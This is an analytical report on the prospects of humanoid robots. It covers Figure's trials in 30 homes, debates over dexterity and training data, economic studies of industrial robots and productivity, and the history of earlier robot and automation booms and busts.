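Factories can arrange parts to suit a robot, but a general-purpose robot also has to cope with places it has never seen. In September 2026 Figure tested this in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them away, or make a bed. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task and no human intervened for safety.

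Figure compared two versions of its control software. It pretrained one on Index, a large collection of recordings of people going about ordinary activities, and started the other from nothing. Both then received the same training for each chore in other places. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists the results:

| Task | Without the human recordings | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
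| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure gives the total without the recordings as 9%, although the counts come to 8%.)

The experiment is well designed because only the pretraining differed between the two versions, and it shows that recordings of people can help a robot in new surroundings. It doesn't show how much better the software is than Figure's previous model, which started from a pretrained vision and language model. The 9% figure is easier to beat because it comes from a version that started from nothing.

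The whole-task scores also make each step look worse than it was. If the robot had the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole room means it managed about 94% of them. Without the recordings it managed about 81%. Cutting failures per toy from 19% to 6% was enough to raise the success rate for the whole room eightfold. By the same arithmetic, further modest gains could soon make a home robot look far more capable, but 94% is still far below the 99.9% that a busy production line may need.

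The robots had practised the chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were unfamiliar. A factory with dozens of small jobs would benefit more from a robot that could learn a new job with almost no practice.

### The argument about hands and data

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoid makers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that people rely on touch when they use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone, and video doesn't record what they detect. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare the signals, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

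Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about the quantity of training data. He wrote in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable to learn from. When people steer a robot to produce examples, eight hours of work yields eight hours of data. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them gather data on the job. Both men have helped found companies that sell non-humanoid warehouse robots, so they, like the humanoid makers, have a commercial interest in the answer.

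In *Introducing Index*, Figure replies that it can get the data directly from people through a phone app. 腾讯科技 reports that Index collects about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or about 2,100 years of human activity per year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years' worth would take 48 years, and it would take far less if the rate keeps rising. The comparison is loose, since a model doesn't learn the same amount from a year of reading as from a year of folding towels. But Goldberg's gap looks much less hopeless than it did in 2025, and the test in 30 homes shows that at least some of what people do carries over to robots.

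Companies can also get more data by sharing it between robots. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics 2 models, released in July, can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new robot body within a few hours. If so, a company could use what one kind of robot has learned to train another.

Brooks's objection has held up better. Handling toys, towels and bedding takes little precision, and a towel fold can be a little crooked. The BMW job allowed an error of 5 millimetres, and fitting a clip or a cable often allows less. CATL's connectors are the best counterexample, but its robots handle the same few connectors all day. Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, reports that Kelleher wants better robot hands more than athletic humanoids. Figure seems to partly agree, since it has put touch sensors in its newest robot's hands.

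The software company Physical Intelligence trained robots on a set of tricky manual tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, and collected less than nine hours of examples for most of them. At $30 an hour, nine hours of someone's time costs $270, well within what a factory could afford for a small job. But the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, Rivière and Denain report, and took about five times as long as a person to turn the key. The cost of raising the success rate from 52% to 99.9% is still unknown, and it will do more than any demonstration to decide whether humanoids are worth buying for niche tasks.

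### What pilots cannot show

A company usually tries a new robot where it is most likely to work. BMW's first job for Figure involved the same three parts and the same fixture every time, and GXO's totes are all made to be easy to carry. Success at such sites is a poor guide to how well a robot would do the average factory job. The maker's engineers are also often close by during a pilot, and if the results leave out their hours, the robot looks more independent than it is.

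Sources give different figures even for the number of robots in use. Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three Dig
robots worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides three months later showed eight. Both could be right if more robots had arrived in between. Besides the robots' hourly output, Nexithon Technologies lists three numbers that are unpublished for Digit's customers: hours worked per robot, the share of time the robot was available, and the share of tasks that needed a person. GXO must know most of these figures for its Georgia warehouse.

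Unsuccessful trials are even harder to find out about. Amazon, which invested in Agility in 2022, began testing Digit in 2023. 钛媒体 cites press reports that by June 2026 Agility's filings no longer listed Amazon as an active customer and that the pilot had ended, although other passages in the filings still mention it. Agility says it completed several pilots and hopes to work with Amazon again once Digit 5 is available. Outsiders can't tell whether Digit was too slow, too unreliable or unnecessary in warehouses that Amazon had already arranged around other machines.

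## What statistical studies say about robots and productivity

Economists have decades of data on industrial robots, but no humanoid has worked anywhere long enough for them to measure its effect on an industry. Most studies find that firms produce more after installing industrial robots. It is harder to establish how much of that growth the robots cause, and estimates range from none to very large.

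### Growing firms buy robots

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) reports that Spanish manufacturers that had started using robots by 1998 had increased their employment by over 50% by 2016, while those that never used robots had reduced theirs by over 20%. Robots may not explain all of this difference, because the firms that used them were already larger, more productive and more likely to export. A firm with a full order book needs more machines and more staff, so it may buy robots because it is growing.

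Economists can reduce this problem by comparing each firm with its own past, which removes lasting differences such as good management. They can also give more weight to non-buyers that resemble the buyers. Neither method helps if the buyers knew something about their future sales that isn't in the data. In that case, economists need an "instrument", something that pushed some firms or industries towards robots but didn't affect their productivity in any other way, and good instruments are rare.

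### Seventeen countries from 1993 to 2007

The best-known estimate comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which compared industries instead of firms. It used the International Federation of Robotics' delivery figures for 17 countries to test whether productivity grew faster where the number of robots per million hours of work rose more. Its instrument was the share of an industry's work in 1980 that robots later became able to do, such as welding. American industries that did a lot of this work in 1980 could not have chosen it with robots in mind.

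Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In their 2015 draft, they put average growth at 2% a year, so robots would account for nearly a fifth of it. Over 14 years, the extra growth would raise output per hour by about 5%.

The estimated 5% gain in output is large for the number of robots involved. Average use rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours worked, or one additional robot for about 650 full-time employees, assuming each works 1,700 hours a year. To raise their output by 5%, that robot would have to add as much as 33 of them produce. Robots can speed up a whole production line or improve quality, but it is hard to believe that one robot typically does the work of 33 people. Factories that bought robots probably modernised in other ways at the same time, and the estimate seems to include some of the benefit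 of those changes.

Graetz and Michaels also found signs of diminishing gains. They divided their observations, each one industry in one country, into four equal groups by growth in robot use. Productivity grew about 3.2 percentage points a year faster in the top group than in the bottom group, and the third group also outpaced the bottom one, though by less. Robot use grew over ten times as much in the top group as in the third, but the difference in productivity growth was nowhere near as large.

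This evidence for diminishing gains is weak, though such gains are plausible because a factory will usually automate its most suitable jobs first. The median industry added only about 0.02 robots per million hours worked, or one for every 29,000 workers, which is too few to affect productivity noticeably. If industries with hardly any robots grew faster for other reasons, the first few robots would look far more valuable than they were.

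### A weaker result within manufacturing

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work*, reran the analysis with the original code. They pointed out that the comparison included farming, mining, construction, utilities and education, which had almost no robots. Because factories differ from schools and farms in many ways that affect productivity, they repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone.

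The table converts their results into yearly growth. Each figure is the estimated difference in labour productivity growth between the industry where robot use rose least and the one where it rose most. The last column gives an approximate 95% range.

| Industries and period | Extra growth (percentage points a year) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All industries, 1993–2007 | 7.5 | 2.2 to 12.8 |
| Manufacturing, 1993–2007 | 1.5 | −4.9 to 7.9 |
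| Manufacturing, 1993–2007, adjusted for workers' ages | 4.4 | 0.3 to 8.5 |
| All industries, 2008–2015 | 2.7 | −2.0 to 7.4 |
| Manufacturing, 2008–2015 | 1.2 | −2.5 to 4.9 |

Adjusting for age matters because industries with ageing workforces have more reason to install robots. If ageing also slows productivity growth, it can hide a gain from the robots. With the adjustment, the estimated effect within manufacturing is large again. But the estimate triples when researchers add a few facts about the workforce, so it might change again if they could add others.

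Bekhtiar and colleagues conclude from the later period that robots have become less relevant at the industry level. But the ranges around their estimates are too wide to rule out a substantial effect. They also lacked the data to adjust for age after 2007, and the period begins with the financial crisis. They did show that another of Graetz and Michaels' instruments, based on how much reaching and handling a job involves, fails within manufacturing. Industries with more of that work adopted fewer robots, the opposite of what the method requires.

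### What happened to the firms that bought robots

Studies of individual firms avoid comparing factories with schools. Koch and colleagues used a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo used customs records, tax files and suppliers' client lists to identify French firms that had bought robots.

| | Spain | France |
| --- | --- | --- |
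| Period | 1990–2016 | 2010–2015 |
| Firms that adopted robots | 644 | 598 |
| Firms that did not | 3,802 | 54,792 |
| Adopters' output | Almost 25% higher within four years | About 20% higher over five years |
| Adopters' employment | About 10% higher | About 11% more hours |
| Labour costs as a share of output (Spain) or value added (France) | 5 to 7 points lower | 4 points lower |

(The French output figure is value added, or sales minus bought-in materials and services.)

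The Spanish output figure may still include some growth that would have happened anyway. Koch and colleagues checked whether firms were already expanding before they reported using robots. Output was about 7% higher in firms that would have robots four years later, even after the researchers gave more weight to similar non-buyers. They found this reassuring because the margin of error includes zero, but accounting for the early growth lowers the estimated gain to about 19%.

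Total factor productivity is a better measure than output alone of whether robots were worth buying, because it compares output with both labour and equipment. A robot that only just covered its cost would raise output per worker but leave total factor productivity about the same.

By that measure, the average Spanish gain was between 0.4% and 1% in the year after a firm used robots. Exporters gained about 1.3%, while other firms had no detectable gain. In the researchers' model, a firm makes a new gain each year it uses robots and keeps nearly all of its earlier gains, so an exporter would be about 13% more productive after ten years. That projection assumes that the gains continue at the same rate, and Spanish robot users did markedly worse than other firms between 2007 and 2014. *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption* (Koch and Manuylov, 2022), a follow-up with a more flexible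 model, again found that robots raised productivity.

The French average combines different results for small and large adopters. When Acemoglu and colleagues counted every firm equally, robot buyers' total factor productivity rose 2.4% more than other firms'. When they weighted firms by employment, the estimated difference was −1.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weighted figure is more relevant to the whole economy because large firms employ most of the people affected.

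Of the 644 Spanish firms that adopted robots, 177, or 27%, later reported that they no longer used them, and another 70 stopped and restarted. Smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop. The survey records only whether a firm uses robots, so some firms may have stopped because they had finished making the one product their robot was made for. Still, conventional robots were a mature technology, and a large minority of buyers didn't keep them in permanent use.

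### Gains at competitors' expense

A firm that cuts its costs with robots can take customers from its rivals, in which case its own growth overstates what robots do for the industry. In France, a 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among a firm's competitors went with a 2.5% fall in the firm's hours of work and a 2.1% fall in its value added, though the value-added estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. In Spain, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to half.

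Industry productivity can still rise as work moves from less efficient firms to more efficient ones. Koch and colleagues suggest that this shift partly explains the gains that Graetz and Michaels found. But adding up the growth of firms that bought robots, without subtracting their rivals' losses, would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

Demand for robots can be stronger than their effect on productivity would justify. Suppose two factories each sell 100 machines a year. One buys robots, lowers its price slightly and sells 120, while the other's sales fall to 80. The robots were a good investment for the first factory, but the two factories together still sell 200 machines. The second factory now has to buy robots too or keep losing customers.

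Evidence on American jobs also suggests that the productivity gain per robot was modest. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that employment and wages fell in areas more exposed to industrial robots. They read this as a sign that robots displaced more work than their productivity gains created. If each robot had cut costs by much more, its owner could have lowered prices, sold much more and hired people for the remaining tasks. However, local data may miss part of the benefit, because customers elsewhere also enjoy the lower prices.

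### A few large users own most of the robots

Small firms rarely buy robots, as French purchases between 2010 and 2015 show:

| Employees in 2010 | Firms | Share that bought robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 5,000 | 21 | 57% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 15% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 1.9% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 0.1% |

The firms that bought robots were about 1% of French manufacturers but employed a fifth of the sector's workers. The French data probably understate small firms' purchases, because the customs records include only imports above €460,000, enough for four or five robots. In Spain, where firms report their own robot use, the gap between large and small firms is narrower. By 2014 about 60% of Spanish manufacturers with more than 200 employees used robots, compared with almost 20% of smaller ones. In Denmark, firms with robots make half of all manufacturing sales, according to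 Humlum (2020).

Robots are just as concentrated by industry. In 2014, 55% of Spanish motor-vehicle firms used them, but only 3% of leather and footwear firms did. Spain's vehicle industry had about 14,200 robots, over four times as many as the metal products industry, the next largest user.

This pattern fits the high fixed cost of installing robots. Few small firms have tried robots, so there is little evidence of what robots would do for them, though humanoid makers could point to these firms as an untapped market. In the Spanish data, the most similar firms, small ones that sold only domestically, were the least likely to benefit.

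### The productivity J-curve

New technology can lower productivity before raising it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A company has to redesign its processes, retrain people and write software before it gets much from a new machine. That work costs money immediately, but official statistics mostly don't count its results as output.

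For example, a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 pumps a week. It assigns ten of them to prepare for robots for a year, and production falls to 900. Measured productivity is down 10%, even though the ten workers are building something useful. If the factory then makes 1,100 pumps a week with the same staff, it recovers the lost production in one year.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson (2025), looked for this pattern in American factories, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. They studied AI used in production, not robots, although factories that used AI also invested more in industrial robots. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on their scale of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

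McElheran and colleagues found a far larger loss, roughly 44%, when they used an instrument based on whether a lack of AI skills had held a factory back. That figure applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on having the skills, and factories short of AI skills probably differ from others in other ways too. In an April 2025 draft, they had put the loss at around 60 percentage points, so its exact size is uncertain.

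There is better evidence that the disruption was real. Half-finished goods piled up in factories that used AI, and older factories stopped using some management routines that had served them well, such as tracking production targets. Factories that had adopted AI by 2017 then grew faster on average up to 2021. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity over the period. But these averages leave out factories that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The data also don't show when, or whether, a typical factory made up its early losses.

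Only 22.8% of about 28,500 American factories used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Early adopters may have been unusually well prepared, in which case later ones could have a harder time.

If humanoids follow a J-curve, poor results in their first years are compatible with large gains later. GXO's 45 humanoid pilots without a return could be the start of one, but the robots could equally be too slow to pay for themselves, and the early figures would look much the same either way. If there is a J-curve, then after two or three years with the same robots on the same job, output per hour at the oldest sites should be rising and people should have to help less often. If someone still blames poor results on a J-curve without such an improvement, no result could disprove the claim.

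The Spanish data show no obvious dip after firms adopt conventional robots. Output was already about 12% higher in the first survey after adoption. But the survey covers robot use only every four years, so it could easily miss a dip in the first year.

### Who keeps the gains

At first, much of the gain goes to the owners of the firms that buy robots. At French firms that adopted robots, value added per hour rose by about 9.5% more than at other firms, while hourly wages rose by less than 1%. Customers also gain through lower prices. French exporters cut their prices after adopting robots, and Graetz and Michaels found that prices fell in industries that used more of them. Bekhtiar and colleagues could not confirm the industry finding within manufacturing alone. Customers' share of the gain grows as more competitors install robots.

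Robot makers did not manage to charge more as their machines improved. In six rich countries, list prices fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, according to Graetz and Michaels' 2015 draft. After adjusting for quality, the fall was about 80%. A buyer in 2005 therefore paid about half as much as in 1990 for a robot about two and a half times as good. Makers can still profit when prices fall if their costs fall too, but buyers received most of the benefit of better robots.

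Even a large effect on productivity would not guarantee a large robot industry. Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They compare this with steam power, which added about 0.35 points a year in Britain between 1850 and 1910, though steam's contribution lasted about four times as long. If they are right, industrial robots have been among the most important modern technologies, yet factories still spend only about $16.7 billion a year on them.

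### From fixed arms to humanoids

We can infer little about humanoids from the size of these estimates. Nearly all the robots in the data are fixed machines that repeat one job, often faster than a person could. UBTech says its factory humanoid is 30% to 50% as productive as a person. A humanoid might make up for that by working longer hours or moving between jobs, but no statistical study has measured the benefit of such flexibility. The Spanish survey recorded only whether a firm used robots, so it counts a firm with one robot the same as a firm with 500.

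The effects of competition are more likely to carry over to humanoids, because they depend on costs rather than the machine's shape. If humanoids become cheaper than workers, the first firms to use them should gain at their rivals' expense, and the rivals will have a strong reason to buy some too. Sales of humanoids could then grow very quickly, even if the industry's productivity gain were small.

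Humanoid makers' profits from such a rush would depend on how easily customers could switch brands. A maker with much better control software could charge more. But Skild AI and Physical Intelligence are developing software for many kinds of robot, and if they sell it to every manufacturer, the makers will have to compete mainly on hardware, as industrial arm makers did while their prices fell.

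## How earlier robot and automation booms ended

Dozens of American companies started making robots in the early 1980s. By 1990 most of the large ones had quit the business, although factories were still buying robots, increasingly from Japanese and European makers. Later enthusiasm for warehouse robots, household robots and self-driving cars led to heavy losses and a few clear successes.

### Twenty slow years, then a rush

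Unimation, a Connecticut company, installed the first commercial robot in 1961, in the car industry, but had sold only 200 by 1970, according to *Programmable Automation Industries*, part of a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. *The Robotmakers* (Anandan, 2017) quotes Stanley Polcyn, Unimation's chief operating officer from 1973, as saying that the technology was the easiest part. Carmakers wanted a financial payback, which Unimation couldn't demonstrate by their accountants' standards, so it emphasized the robots' reliability instead.

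Demand picked up in the late 1970s, when American carmakers were losing customers to foreign rivals. Robot sales in the United States rose from $6 million in 1970 to $90 million in 1980 and $185 million in 1982, according to Schatz's MIT thesis, *The Strategic Evolution of the Robotics Industry* (1983). The US International Trade Commission (USITC) gives a lower figure of $143 million for American producers' shipments in 1982. By the end of that year American factories had about 6,200 robots, two-fifths of them in the car industry.

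More than 50 companies entered some part of the business within a few years, including IBM, General Electric, General Motors, Westinghouse and Bendix. Some wanted experience they could use in their own factories. Schatz thought that companies like General Electric and Westinghouse, which were old rivals, joined partly because they saw competitors joining and did not want to miss out.

Entering the robot business was easy because a newcomer could license a finished arm from a Japanese or European maker, as IBM, General Electric and Westinghouse all did. But because anyone could do this, it gave none of them a lasting advantage. Unimation's share of the American market fell from 44% in 1980 to 32% in 1982.

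### What investors paid in the 1980s

Westinghouse bought Unimation, then the world's best-known robot maker, for $107 million in late 1982. Unimation's parent company, Condec, received $83 million, and public shareholders received $24 million, at $21 a share. Unimation had 32% of a $185 million market, or about $59 million in sales, so Westinghouse paid less than twice Unimation's yearly sales. By comparison, on 1 December 2026 Unitree's shares were worth nearly 130 times its sales over the previous twelve months.

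Other prices were higher, but still modest beside today's. Prab Robots, which listed in 1981, traded at 36.5 times its 1982 earnings. Automatix, which combined robots with cameras, sold 1.15 million shares at $19 each in early 1983, before it had made a profit. Government bonds paid over 10% a year at the time, which made distant profits worth less than they are now. But interest rates can explain only part of the large gap between prices then and now.

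Investors in the 1980s had few robot shares to choose from, because most of the big robot makers were small divisions of very large companies. Schatz describes strong demand for shares in companies that made only robots, and mentions a few start-ups whose products seemed designed to appeal more to investors than to customers. But most of the money at risk belonged to industrial companies, so the boom was mainly one of corporate spending.

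Robot sales grew quickly, but the makers lost money on them. One industry participant estimated that makers spent about $500 million in 1982 to earn $200 million. Laura Conigliaro, the industry's leading analyst, called it "profitless prosperity". About 100 American vendors shared that $200 million, an average of $2 million each, and customers needed a lot of help to make a robot work. Some vendors that had charged $100,000 for a robot began charging $30,000 for the robot and $70,000 for support.

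### Forecasts and what customers ordered

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US robot sales in 1985 | 1983 | $500 million | $443 million |
| US robot sales in 1990 | 1984 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $517 million |
| Robots in US factories in 1990 | 1984 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 37,000 in 1991 |
| Sales of GMF Robotics in 1990 | 1985 | $500 million | $223 million |

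The 1985 outcome is a trade association's count of shipments, given in the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987). The later outcomes come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). *Time* reported in 1987 that some people had once expected as much as $4 billion by 1990, nearly eight times the actual figure.

The forecast for 1985 was only about 13% too high, which would have suggested that the forecasters understood the market just before growth stopped. Fast growth in humanoid shipments up to 2026 is similarly weak support for forecasts of 2030 or 2035.

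Figures for 1985 vary. The Los Angeles Times reports orders of $388 million, and Tech Monitor reports sales of $483 million. Even if the lower figure is right, the market grew only about 6% a year from 1985 to 1990, after more than 40% a year in the early 1980s.

The forecasters had some basis for their numbers, because the largest customers were announcing enormous plans. Ford had about 1,500 robots worldwide and expected to have 6,000 to 7,000 by 1990, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Robots in an auto lab show off the drill that assembly lines*. General Motors expected to have more than 20,000 by then, over half the number that all American factories actually had in 1991. GXO's letter of intent for up to 1,000 humanoids likewise reflects a large customer's hopes.

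### What General Motors got for its money

General Motors (GM) was the world's largest carmaker when Roger Smith became chairman in 1981. Japanese companies were building small cars better and more cheaply, and Smith believed that automation would let GM overtake them. According to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, the plan cost $40 billion to $45 billion, most of it for factory automation.

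Robots can't have been more than a small part of the $45 billion GM spent. American customers bought less than $2 billion worth of robots in total from 1980 to 1986, if 1981 sales fell between those of 1980 and 1982. GM accounted for about 40% of the market. If it also spent twice the price of each robot on installing it, its robots cost a little over $2 billion, or about 5% of the $45 billion. GM's finance chief said in 1986 that the company had spent the money "on the automotive business". According to Assembly Magazine, the programme also paid for new plants in six American states, so its failure is more evidence about Smith's whole strategy than about robot arms.

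The best-known plant was Detroit-Hamtramck, which GM opened in 1985 with plans for 4,500 workers, 260 robots and 60 cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). According to analyst Maryann Keller's book *Rude Awakening*, as retold in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, painting robots sprayed each other, computers sent the wrong instructions, so that some cars received the wrong body parts, and production stopped for hours while technicians corrected software. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half its capacity, according to a University of Texas summary of reporting by The Economist.

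Tuck compares GM's output of 11.7 cars per employee with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. These figures exaggerate Toyota's lead if Toyota bought more of its parts from other companies, because GM employed workers to make over two-thirds of its own. A Californian plant that GM ran jointly with Toyota offers a fairer comparison. It used relatively simple machinery and had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country, according to the Christian Science Monitor's 1986 article *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Toyota's way of organising work evidently mattered more than the number of robots.

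GM had early evidence that its plan was not working. By 1985 its internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage was as large as four years earlier. GM kept spending, and its finance chief pointed out in 1986 that the $34.7 billion it planned to invest over the next few years would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan. GM's shares rose 35% between 1981 and 1987, while Ford's market value increased sevenfold.

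Hamtramck later recovered. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing unproved and badly chosen technology improved production, and he gave most of the credit for later progress to the workers. Productivity rose 65% between 1986 and 1991, but that figure overstates the improvement, since a plant that goes from half to full capacity with the same staff doubles its productivity. The factory also made the cars easier to build, which was cheaper than using robots to assemble the more complicated designs. For example, a Cadillac Seville's bumper system needed 217 fasteners in the 1990 model and 34 in the 1992 model.

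### The shake-out

GMF Robotics, a joint venture between GM and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, shows how much the industry depended on one customer. It sold 332 robots in 1983 and 1,208 in 1984, when GM accounted for about 70% of its business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. Carmakers then withdrew $90 million of orders, and GMF's sales fell to $103 million in 1987, about the same as in 1984.

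Tech Monitor reports that American robot sales fell by a quarter in 1986, while the Chicago Fed's figures show shipments almost unchanged. The most likely explanation is that Tech Monitor's figures are for new orders, which fall before deliveries do. If so, shipments were a poor early sign of the downturn, and a humanoid maker's shipments could also hold up for months after its customers have stopped ordering.

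American makers faced growing imports as well as a slump in orders. Shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million, according to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. The combined total rose about 6%, though it is only a rough guide to domestic demand because some American robots were exported. American customers were apparently spending about as much on robots as before, but much more of it on foreign ones. The American industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989, and in 1989 it used only 54% of its capacity.

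Unimation had kept making hydraulic robots, which move by fluid pressure, while customers switched to electric ones. It had 1,000 employees when Westinghouse bought it and five a few years later, Polcyn told Anandan. Westinghouse sold it to the Swiss company Stäubli in 1989. Cincinnati Milacron, the largest American manufacturer still making robots, announced in 1991 that it would sell to the Swiss-based group ABB.

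The owners who sold Unimation to Westinghouse in 1982 gained the most from it. They received cash before the slump, and Westinghouse's shareholders bore the later losses.

### Why Japanese and European makers survived

American researchers had tried to build robots that worked as people do, while factories bought simpler machines. According to the Chicago Fed, early American models were often complex, expensive and in need of frequent maintenance, while Japanese and European models were mechanically simpler and cheaper. Some American engineers blamed their customers, who they thought were too cautious. Both accounts could be true, since a cautious buyer has good reason to avoid a machine that often breaks.

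Japanese makers also had a much larger home market. Japanese factories were short of workers, and the government offered tax incentives to companies that bought robots. It also arranged for 24 robot makers and ten insurance companies to set up a leasing firm for small manufacturers. Robot makers learned from their customers at home and lowered their costs before they exported much. By 1991 Japan had 176,000 industrial robots, nearly five times as many as the United States, though some Japanese counts included simpler machines.

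Investors would still have struggled to choose the right Japanese company. Japan had about 250 robot vendors in the early 1980s, and competition had cut the market share of Kawasaki, the country's first robot maker, to about 6.5%. China's 150 humanoid makers are in a similar position. As a group they may beat foreign competitors, but any one of them could still be a poor investment.

After the boom, robot prices fell to between a third and half of their 1982 level, the president of GMF's successor, GMFanuc, told the Los Angeles Times (1991). IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* reports that robot use caught up with the old forecasts in 2005, about twenty years late. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit that arrives twenty years late is worth 15% of the same profit on time. An investor could therefore have been right that factories would want robots and still have paid more than six times what the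 shares were worth.

Cognex, one of the lasting American successes, sells vision systems (cameras and software) that inspect parts and guide robot arms. Founded in 1981, it earned $114 million on sales of $994 million in 2025. But *Programmable Automation Industries* counted over 100 suppliers of vision systems in the early 1980s, so investors could not easily avoid the risk by buying shares in suppliers instead of robot makers.

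GM still buys robots for its Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that GM recently installed about 50 robot arms made by Fanuc, its old partner. The Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift* describes them as collaborative robots.

### Kiva and the warehouse

Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company founded in 2003, made one of the most successful robots of the 2000s. In a large warehouse, workers spend much of their time walking to shelves. Kiva's low, wheeled robots slid under the shelves and carried them to the workers. The workers still picked out the goods by hand, so the robots didn't have to recognise a shampoo bottle. The robots followed markers on a flat floor, in an area closed to people where they didn't have to avoid forklifts.

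Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million in cash. It had recently acquired Zappos and the owner of Diapers.com, two online shops that used Kiva's robots, so it could see what the robots saved before it bid. Kiva had raised only tens of millions of dollars, and its investors did very well.

Amazon soon stopped selling the robots to other companies, and in 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. Investors could share in that growth only by buying stock in Amazon as a whole. Former customers had to find other suppliers, which created an opening for new warehouse-robot companies. A factory that organizes its work around one start-up's humanoids runs a similar risk of losing its supplier.

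### Two companies with the same idea

Universal Robots, a Danish company, and Rethink Robotics, from Boston, sold collaborative robot arms to small and medium-sized manufacturers. Rodney Brooks, who now argues that humanoids won't soon learn dexterity, founded Rethink. Rethink's first robot, Baxter, went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000. It had two arms and a screen with a face, and a worker could teach it a job by moving its arms. Springs in its joints made it safe to work beside but made precise movements harder.

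Universal sold a simpler single arm that could repeat a movement accurately, and other companies supplied grippers and tools for it. Rethink closed in October 2018 after raising about $150 million. By then Universal's yearly revenue was approaching $250 million, and it hired more than 20 of Rethink's former employees, according to *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* from ASME, an engineers' association. ASME says Rethink's designs did not meet the needs of its target manufacturers.

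The American test-equipment maker Teradyne bought Universal in 2015 for $285 million, plus further payments if it met its targets. Universal's founders and early investors did well, but the market stayed smaller than enthusiasts had expected. Universal's revenue was a little under $300 million in 2024, only about a quarter more than six years earlier.

### Robots for company

Jibo was a small talking robot that turned towards people, recognised faces and told jokes. Its makers raised over $3 million from the public in 2014 and about $70 million from investors, but didn't deliver the robot until 2017, when it sold for $899. Amazon's smart speakers, which cost far less, could already play music and answer questions. The company sold its assets in 2018, and the following year owners learned that the servers Jibo relied on would close.

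Pepper, a wheeled humanoid made for the Japanese group SoftBank, went on sale in 2015, and the first 1,000 offered to the public sold out within a minute. Shops, banks and restaurants used it to greet visitors, but many customers did not renew their rental contracts. SoftBank stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000.

Pepper is the closest precedent for the many humanoids that now greet visitors or dance at shows. Makers shipped more humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 than SoftBank made Peppers in total, but Pepper sold tens of thousands of units without becoming a lasting business. The new robots move much better, and their software might let them do more than talk. But if customers mainly want a novelty, better movement may only delay a fall in demand.

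### Robot makers that listed through SPACs in 2021

In 2020 and 2021, low interest rates and enthusiasm for technology shares brought hundreds of SPACs to the American stock market. These were shell companies like the one Agility merged with in 2026, and their shares usually cost about $10.

Berkshire Grey, which made robotic systems for sorting and packing goods, merged with a SPAC in July 2021 in a deal that valued it at about $2.7 billion. In 2022 it had about $66 million of sales but lost over $100 million. SoftBank bought the company in 2023 for $1.40 a share, so a shareholder who had bought at $10 and held lost 86%.

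Sarcos, which made powered suits and remote-controlled robots for heavy work, merged two months after Berkshire Grey did, at a valuation of about $1.3 billion. In July 2023 it combined every six of its shares into one, so a shareholder who had paid $10 a share before then needs a price of $60 to break even. That November it stopped developing its robots commercially to focus on software, and it later renamed itself Palladyne AI. The new shares traded below $1 in late 2023 but recovered part of the loss in 2024.

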